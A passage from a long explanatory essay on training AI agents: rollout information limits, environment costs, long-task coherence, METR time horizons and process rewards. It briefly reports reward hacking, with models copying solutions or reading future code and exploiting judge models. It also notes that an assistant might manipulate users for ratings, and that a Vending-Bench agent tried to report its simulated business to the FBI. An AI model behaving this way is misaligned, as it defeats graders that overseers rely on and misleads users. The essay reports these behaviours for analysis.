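bits. At a success rate of 50%, this is exactly 1. At 1%, a success is surprising and worth −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure is worth just −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits, because it was what everyone expected. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

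| Success rate | Most information per rollout | Rollouts needed for one bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 |

The length of the rollout doesn't appear in the formula. After a million tokens of work, the agent still gets at most one bit.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. Long agent tasks may take a million tokens, so training on their outcomes offers roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation. He cites Steve Newman's point that an agent would improve very slowly if each project took a month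 and yielded a single bit. Agents can work faster than people and run many projects at once, so elapsed time matters less than this suggests, though they can't speed up a project that has to wait for a battery to age.

In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel focused on how often a model succeeds. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving the right answer, seeing that answer gives it about 17 bits of information, while learning that a guess was wrong gives it almost none. This gap exists when there are many possible answers, but not when there are only two, because ruling out one reveals the other. Low success rates also make learning erratic, since most batches contain no successes and then a single lucky one changes the weights sharply. Patel therefore thinks developers have to keep tasks at the right difficulty as the model improves.

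Neither writer concluded that outcome training can't work. Ord stressed that his figures are upper limits, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Patel pointed out that a web page may explain how to do a job but seldom includes the thinking that led someone to notice and correct a mistake. Ord expected models to become very good at the tasks companies chose for training, but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that larger pretraining runs had produced.

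*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why outcome training works when a pass or fail carries so few bits. Outcome training often produces strong gains within ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works worse, even though imitation provides far more information, with a signal for every token. The post suggests that most of the imitation signal concerns incidental wording, which obscures the part that matters for success, whereas a pass or fail is entirely about success. The post is openly speculative and reports no experiments of its own, but its explanation fits these two facts better than a simple count of bits does.

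It also concedes that a few bits can't take a model far from where it started. Outcome training couldn't teach a model language from scratch, for example. Developers therefore increasingly use mid-training first, teaching the model to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want until it succeeds often enough for outcome training to start. They still need records of long work for this earlier stage, but the records only have to get the model to succeed occasionally.

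The same post restates the bitter lesson in statistical terms. Variance is random error from having too few examples, and bias is systematic error from a method's built-in assumptions. More data and computation reduce variance but can't remove bias. Some bias helps when data are scarce, because it leaves less to learn, but it becomes a handicap once there is enough data. A rule that the battery agent must always outline first is one such bias. If this account is right, written procedures should last longest in work for which developers have few training tasks.

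Ord has also questioned how far companies can afford to scale up outcome training. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that training needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

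### What a training environment costs

Before the battery agent can learn from its results, developers have to build a training environment, which consists of the actions an agent can take and the surroundings that respond to them, such as a file system or a copy of a website. Each task also needs a prompt and a grader. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb in which an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The grader only has to check the final answer. For the battery agent, developers might save a fixed collection of papers and web pages, so that every rollout searches the same material. They would then need questions about it and a way to grade whole reports.

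SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of training on an existing task. They assumed 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. They also assumed that a company would use each task five times.

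| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computation to train on one task | $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

At these prices, 2,000 battery questions at $1,000 each would cost $2 million, and training on them another $4.8 million. With longer rollouts of five million tokens, the computation would cost $24,000 per task, and each rollout would still provide at most one bit of information.

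Large developers can afford this. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and forecasts put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at around $19 billion. Their interviewees worried more about quality. Models find ways to get a reward without doing the work, such as looking up the solution or reading later versions of the code that already contain the fix. Making a grader robust against this takes many rounds of revision. Tasks also can't be too hard or too easy. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, at which a rollout carries at most 0.14 to 0.19 bits of information, and one would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

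The interviewees found it easy enough to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work, partly because contractors may secretly have a language model do the work. Even software tasks with automatic tests can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, says that a spot check of 138 of the benchmark's tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. Developers who struggle to write sound tests for short software repairs will find it much harder to write a sound grader for a report on battery safety.

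### Human knowledge or experience?

All this expert labour supports Rogers's claim in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge, while giving researchers less control over the training data. She thinks people were wrong to treat Sutton's example of games as a model for language. Developers of a chess program can generate as many games as they need, choose which positions to train on and rely equally on the result of every game. But people have to write text, its quality depends on their incentives, and developers of language models have to train on whatever text is available.

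Rogers sees the same dependence in how companies choose training data. They now often test different data mixtures and keep those that raise scores on selected benchmarks. She compares this to old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common cases well because a few patterns account for much of language. But there are many rare cases, and nobody knows which of them the model has missed.

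In her view, synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, still depends on people, because the model that writes it learned from them. In her slides for *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, she says that such text can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply new facts to put in it. She concludes that wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model, progress will need better contributions from people as well as better methods. She wants ways to trace what a model learned back to the people who supplied it, so that they have a reason to keep contributing.

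Her argument is most convincing for facts and language. The battery agent can't work out the result of an unpublished fire test, however much computation it uses. Her argument is weaker for skills that an agent can test against something other than human opinion. Google's Stellar Colosseum harness helped produce new proofs, and a compiler can reject a program no matter who wrote it. A model may get its starting methods from people and then learn from results which of them work.

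Sutton is less willing to accept human text as a starting point. He said in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if they act. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing makes one answer better than another. Patel replied that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and that the model can then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that one could begin with human knowledge in principle, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because people became locked into it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of the bitter lesson.

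Part of this objection applies to pretraining but not to an agent trained on outcomes. An agent rewarded for passing a test has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. When Patel cited gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof. But he distinguished mathematics, where the rules are known, from the physical world, whose behaviour an agent has to discover.

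Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, have proposed an alternative they call the era of experience. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into an era of simulation, with systems such as AlphaGo, an era of human data that began with GPT-3, and an era of experience that began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof learned mathematics largely by trying out steps in a formal proof system, which accepts only valid ones. In the next stage Silver and Sutton imagine, agents would learn over long streams of experience instead of short conversations. They would act directly on their surroundings, get rewards from what happens there instead of human judgements made in advance, and plan in terms of their own experience.

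Under this proposal, a battery agent's reward might depend on whether later fire tests confirm the warnings in its report. No expert would have to judge the report, but each result might take months to arrive, and the agent would get very few of them. The proposal addresses the dependence on human knowledge by relying more on feedback that is often slow.

By 2026 Sutton had a more balanced view of language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He says they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but their dependence on the internet, which is finite, may eventually hold them back. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, adds that a human expert still has to decide which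 synthetic data are good. If no one knows how a drone could navigate by echoes, as a bat does, nobody can write the right training data for it, but the drone might learn from its own flights.

Javed says he accepts pretraining itself and mainly objects that models stop learning once people start using them. Oak Lab plans to fix this with new algorithms that can update a model from a single stream of experience without damaging what it has already learned. This is still a plan, and both men have a commercial interest in it.

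### Ways around the shortage

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that a typical agent benchmark contains a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but not to train one. The quickest way to get more tasks is to generate them. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi and colleagues trained small models on 3,255 automatically generated tasks.

Their program first has a language model invent a command-line task and write down the exact files and results involved, which the trained agent never sees. The model then sets up a simulated computer for the task, with up to three rounds of repairs if the setup fails its tests. Next it writes tests for the finished work, and the program checks that these fail before the work begins. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the program keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. This step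 removed about half of the candidate tasks.

The method addresses the shortage of tasks, since no person wrote or checked them individually. But it can't produce a task that o3 never solves, and o3 solved about half of the tasks that remained on every attempt. The tasks were also short, with agents limited to 16 turns and 16,000 tokens during training. On the harder tasks written by people, many of the failures were in specialised fields such as bioinformatics, where the model lacked the necessary knowledge. More generated tasks of the same kind would not have supplied that knowledge, which is Rogers's point about form and content.

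For work without a simple test, developers write rubrics and have a language model apply them. A rubric for the battery report might ask whether each source supports its claim and whether the report compares cells in the same state of charge. A rubric with ten independent lines can provide up to ten bits per rollout instead of one, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial scores. Scoring individual steps would provide more feedback still, but it has its own problems. Rubrics are also expensive and reintroduce human judgement. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A model trained for long enough against another model's judgements also learns to exploit them, as DeepSeek found.

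Developers would need far less data on long work if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. In 2025, optimists expected training in many different environments to teach agents a general ability to stay on task. Sceptics expected more training to let agents handle only slightly longer tasks, at a steeply rising cost. The experiments by He, Li and colleagues suggest that skills don't carry over automatically, because models trained on single operations hardly improved on sequences that mixed several kinds.

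How much an agent needs training examples that last for months depends on what makes a task long. On some jobs, a capable newcomer could take over at any point after a quick look at the notes. An agent can treat such a job as a chain of short ones, so it has less need for long examples. Other jobs depend on months of accumulated knowledge about one company or one tangled program, and none of that knowledge is on the internet. The long-form data argument applies much better to these jobs. The battery report is mostly the first kind, provided the agent's notes record which sources it kept and why it rejected the others.

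Companies are also collecting the workflow records that were missing in 2025. When a programmer works with an agent, the software can record every command, error and correction. Barber and Denain say the coding company Cursor can turn such user data into training tasks. In the Sequoia interview, Javed says Cursor has used data from many users to update the weights of its autocomplete model, and he believes it has done the same with its agent model, Composer.

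Other companies buy such records. 硅星人 reports that a record of one user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work costs around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). These records reduce the shortage where people already use agents heavily, which is mostly in software. They help less with jobs that people still do in meetings and in their heads. The feedback is also unreliable, because a user who accepts an agent's work may not have checked it. The records can contain confidential material.

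### Which predictions of delay have held up?

The prediction that companies would have to pay people for data on how they work has held up well. The data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), and argued that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has a commercial interest in that claim because he sells such knowledge, but his customers' spending supports it.

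The predicted long delay has not happened, at least in software, where measured time horizons have kept lengthening rapidly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel suggests why. He still considers models extremely inefficient learners. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics. But a company can spread that cost over billions of uses, so it can afford to teach a model any common task, even inefficiently. The argument for delay relied on too low an estimate of what companies would spend, and on the mistaken assumption that imitation was nearly the only way to learn long work.

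Patel's explanation also implies that rare tasks will come last, which fits Ord's prediction of narrower progress. The *Endless Terminals* results fit that prediction too, because agents improved greatly on the generated tasks and barely on others, though these were small models. Nobody has run a clean test of Ord's prediction on the strongest models, because their developers don't publish the tasks they train on. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how unevenly public tests cover different jobs. It found at least one task with five or more benchmark prompts in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Companies may have private training tasks for the rest, and Mercor has an interest in finding gaps that it could fill.

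Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year, companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task and increasingly give up cheap generated ones. As sellers of environments, they had a reason to expect high prices. In interviews some months later, Barber and Denain found that most prices were $200 to $2,000 per task, so prices had risen more slowly than predicted. Researchers still generate tasks, though mostly for smaller models than the flagship ones Erdil and colleagues had in mind.

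Sutton expects learning from experience to overtake language models but gives no date, so his prediction can't have failed yet. Meanwhile, companies have combined the two by starting with human text and adding more and more training on results, an approach Patel defended and Sutton distrusted. It works best where a computer can supply the results. For the battery report, developers still have to pay people who know about batteries for much of the feedback.

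## Do agents still lose the thread on long tasks?

Besides the shortage of training data, sceptics in 2025 pointed out that agents became incoherent on long jobs, doing worse as the work went on even when they could do each part separately. If models can't learn to avoid this, people will have to keep building plans, checklists and note-keeping rules into harnesses. In software, the problem has shrunk quickly. The best public models now have an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. They still aren't reliable, but their failures on vaguer work have more to do with poor judgement than with losing track of the task.

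Incoherence takes several forms. Suppose the battery agent spends hundreds of steps on a report about home storage batteries. Its errors can compound, as when it misreads one temperature and then bases three comparisons on it. It can forget the goal and drift into writing about electric cars. It can search again for a standard it has already read because compaction removed the record. It can announce that the report is finished when two sections are missing. It can also copy its own mistakes, since a model that has learned to continue text in the same manner is likely to add more unsourced claims to a draft that already contains several.

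### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) drew attention to this effect. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, so progress can seem to be slowing on such tests while the length of job a model can finish is growing fast.

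### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person instead of the number of steps. It hires people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

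The horizon measures difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

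In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of these results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate S then decays with task length t like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T as the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability s is therefore T × log₂(1/s). At 80% success, the horizon is about a third as long as at 50%, since log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322. At 99%, it is about a seventieth as long. The table applies this formula to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and to METR's best figure from November 2026.

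| Success rate | GPT-5 | Best public model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (measured) | 137 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% (predicted) | 44 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 90% (predicted) | 21 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 99% (predicted) | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |

If Ord's model is right, an agent with an even chance of completing a software task of more than three working days is dependable only on tasks of less than half an hour. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well. He suggested that longer tasks have more subtasks, and that failing any one means failing the whole task. He left open whether the model holds for other kinds of work.

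According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, while Ord's model predicts 44. If the best model of November 2026 had the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. As of October 2026, METR had published no 80% figure for the newest models, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons for any model. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

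### Why the half-life model breaks down

METR's repeated runs suggest that random slips cause only some of the failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally runs an agent six times on each task. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would fail on only one task in 64. So GPT-5 could not do many of these tasks however often it tried. It probably could not do some shorter tasks either, which would help explain why its 80% horizon was so low.

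Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, whereas a constant failure rate per minute would make the longer tasks far riskier. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

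The model's most important flaw is that it treats every mistake as fatal. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it fixed none. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth in horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and better able to adapt to mistakes. This fits the later finding that outcome training helps agents largely by teaching them to recover and persist.

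An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. A failed test exposes a bug in a program, but copying a temperature from the wrong row of a table produces no error message. Ord's model may therefore describe the battery report better than it describes software.

### How agents failed in 2025

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a few words and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew.

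To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Using a larger model did not remove this effect, but letting the model reason before it answered largely did. The pⁿ calculation therefore underestimates how often agents succeed when they repair their mistakes, and overestimates it when they imitate them.

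Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, tested agents on running a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500 and had to order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each step was easy, but a full run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task. Yet every model had runs that failed badly. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into strange loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime.

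Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so more memory alone was unlikely to prevent them. Later models did much better. Andon Labs then introduced Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a whole year and again starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 the following February. The two versions differ too much to compare their scores directly, but an agent that stopped ordering stock halfway through the year could not have earned that much.

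### Measurements from late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons on its largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

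The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours.

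Forecasters have found the pace hard to predict even less than a year ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought the January guess was much too low, although METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

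Agents look less capable on real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

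Part of this gap comes from the tasks. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a newcomer to start on them. Someone at OpenAI who asks an agent to change the serving code may leave much unsaid about how the system works and what would count as a good change. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. An agent that fails an underspecified request may have lacked information from the start rather than lost the thread.

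The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole paid freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often their results are at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These projects take people many hours, so an agent that regularly lost track of the brief could not have scored 41%.

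### Poor judgement or lost threads?

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in that round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work on analysing a data centre.

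Epoch's graders found that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on a first attempt resembles stopping early, but the other weaknesses aren't failures of memory or persistence.

METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is a fairly short task, so length can't be the main difficulty there.

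*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models worked through 36 long engineering problems, such as making a program faster or training a better model. Each run lasted 2 to 12 hours. The agent started with a working but poor solution, improved it repeatedly and could get a score for each version. Every model attempted every problem three times in the same harness, Claude Code. The tests took place in June and July 2026, so the models are older than the ones Epoch tested in November.

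Weaker models could often find a competitive solution in one run but could not reliably repeat it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 when the researchers averaged each model's three runs, but by only 0.122 when they compared each model's best run.

Six of the seven models kept most of their progress, submitting final versions that scored between 93% and 99% of their best. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 80%, because it made late changes that spoiled good solutions and did not undo them. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 2.5 scored versions per run on average, and its first already reached 84% of its eventual best. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged almost 12 versions, starting at 53% of its eventual best and finishing well ahead of Gemini. This fits Epoch's complaint about reliance on first attempts.

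Li, Yang and colleagues also tested whether a long history helps or confuses an agent. They stopped runs near the midpoint and continued each from the same solution with two copies of the agent. One kept its history and notes, and the other started without the history, the notes or the comments in the code. For six of the seven models, the next version of the solution scored higher with the history. The gain was 0.036 for Opus 4.7, and the largest gain was 0.145, for LongCat-2.0. The agents could see from the history which ideas had already failed and which settings worked. In fewer cases the history hurt, because it preserved a false conclusion or kept the agent working on a solution that it could not improve much further.

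### Remedies, and who designs them

The simplest remedy is to have the agent keep notes in a file. If the harness prescribes what goes into the notes and when the agent must read them, this is a hand-built procedure. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several such designs in a simulation where the agent makes deliveries around a city for profit. GPT-5 mini, a small model, made an average hourly profit of 8.54 with basic memory and 30.67 with MemoryBank, a system that gives the model compact guidance for its next decision. Memories that mainly returned raw observations helped much less, and even MemoryBank helped less when the model used a different method of reasoning. On shorter puzzles, the benefits of memory were less consistent.

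Notes can also pass on bad habits. Li, Yang and colleagues designed an exercise in which each model wrote down lessons from one problem and used them on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing failed changes. Without them, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. But Opus 4.7's notes included storing results for reuse, and it spent six rounds applying this to a problem in which almost every input was new, which only slowed the program down.

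Another remedy is to start again with an empty context window and a short handover file, as Anthropic's harnesses for long-running work do. This removes old mistakes that the model might imitate, the problem Sinha and colleagues found. It also removes whatever the file leaves out, and the midpoint experiment suggests that this can hurt performance. The procedure is hand-built when engineers decide when to restart and what the file contains. Freehand instead lets the model write its own notes and delete old text.

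Compaction has moved furthest from hand-built rules to learning. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Outcome training can teach this skill the same way it teaches an agent to check sources, because the reward at the end of a rollout also applies to the summaries the model wrote along the way.

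*MemAgent* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the principle on long documents. The model read a text in pieces and rewrote a fixed-size memory after each one, and the researchers rewarded it only for its final answer. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, it could answer questions about texts of 3.5 million tokens with less than a 5% loss in accuracy. Finding facts in a document is easier than running a project, but this result weakens the claim that models need scarce records of long human work to learn what to remember. The model learned what to put in its memory, though people still decided that the memory should be text and how long it could be.

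Some remedies come from a program that revises the harness. Li, Yang and colleagues had Opus 4.8 revise a harness over four rounds, and the model added the instruction "Before you finish, restore your best". An engineer could have written the same line after watching DeepSeek-V4-Pro make its own solutions worse. The revised harness improved results on similar problems but not clearly on unrelated ones.

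### How much delay does incoherence still explain?

The trend in time horizons gives a rough estimate of when agents could complete the six-month projects in the AI 2027 forecast. Such a project comes to about 1,000 hours of work, which is 37 times the current horizon of 27 hours, or a little over five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would have an even chance of completing one after about 19 months, in the middle of 2028. Reaching 80% reliability would take roughly nine months longer if the ratio METR measured between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held. Even if the current horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only about four months. A slower trend would matter more, since at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper, an even chance on a six-month project would be three years away.

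This calculation extends the trend well beyond any task METR has measured, and it covers only software work with checkable answers. For such work, incoherence might account for a delay of one to three years, far less than the decades some sceptics expected. A 50% chance of success isn't enough for a developer who needs an agent to finish a three-day job every time, so they still have good reason to add checkpoints and a rule for restoring the best version.

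Incoherence explains less of the delay in work that is hard to score. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, yet agents can now work coherently for much longer. Better notes and compaction would not have helped the models in Epoch's tests recognise which findings mattered. The battery agent has the same difficulty if it works steadily through 300 sources, remembers what the user asked, and then gives a minor laboratory result more space than a recall of 10,000 home batteries.

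## Should training judge the steps as well as the result?

If an agent works steadily but misjudges what matters, developers can try to train its judgement directly. With process rewards, the battery agent could earn points for individual steps, such as checking that two fire tests used cells in the same state of charge or following up a recall as soon as it finds one. This puts a human standard for how to do the work into training instead of the harness. The rule then doesn't have to be written into the agent's instructions, which also means people can't read it there.

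On Sutton's argument, rewarding individual steps is still hand-built procedure, and outcome training should eventually beat it. Supporters of process rewards reply that step scores provide much more feedback than one pass or fail at the end of a long rollout. They also argue, on safety grounds, that step scores may keep an agent to methods people understand, which could be worth some loss of performance. Experiments support the feedback argument mainly where the result is hard to check. There is some striking evidence for the safety argument, but only from small, artificial tests.

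### Early experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models. The researchers, at DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of word problems for schoolchildren. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which shows the model what every step should look like, though it is not a process reward.

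The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with imitation. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator, although the raters disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. In one solution, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly concluded that he uses 12 masks in two days. But outcome feedback requires people to supply far less text, one to four tokens for a final answer compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

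Uesato and colleagues also trained models to act as judges. One was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet it agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the solver on this judge's scores instead of the answer key, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A judge can therefore learn something close to a standard for good steps from results alone, at least in arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and feedback on results to diverge more in other fields. For example, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

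In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved on to harder competition problems. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained a judge to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The judge's score for a solution is the product of these probabilities. A solution with steps at 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.40 scores about 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

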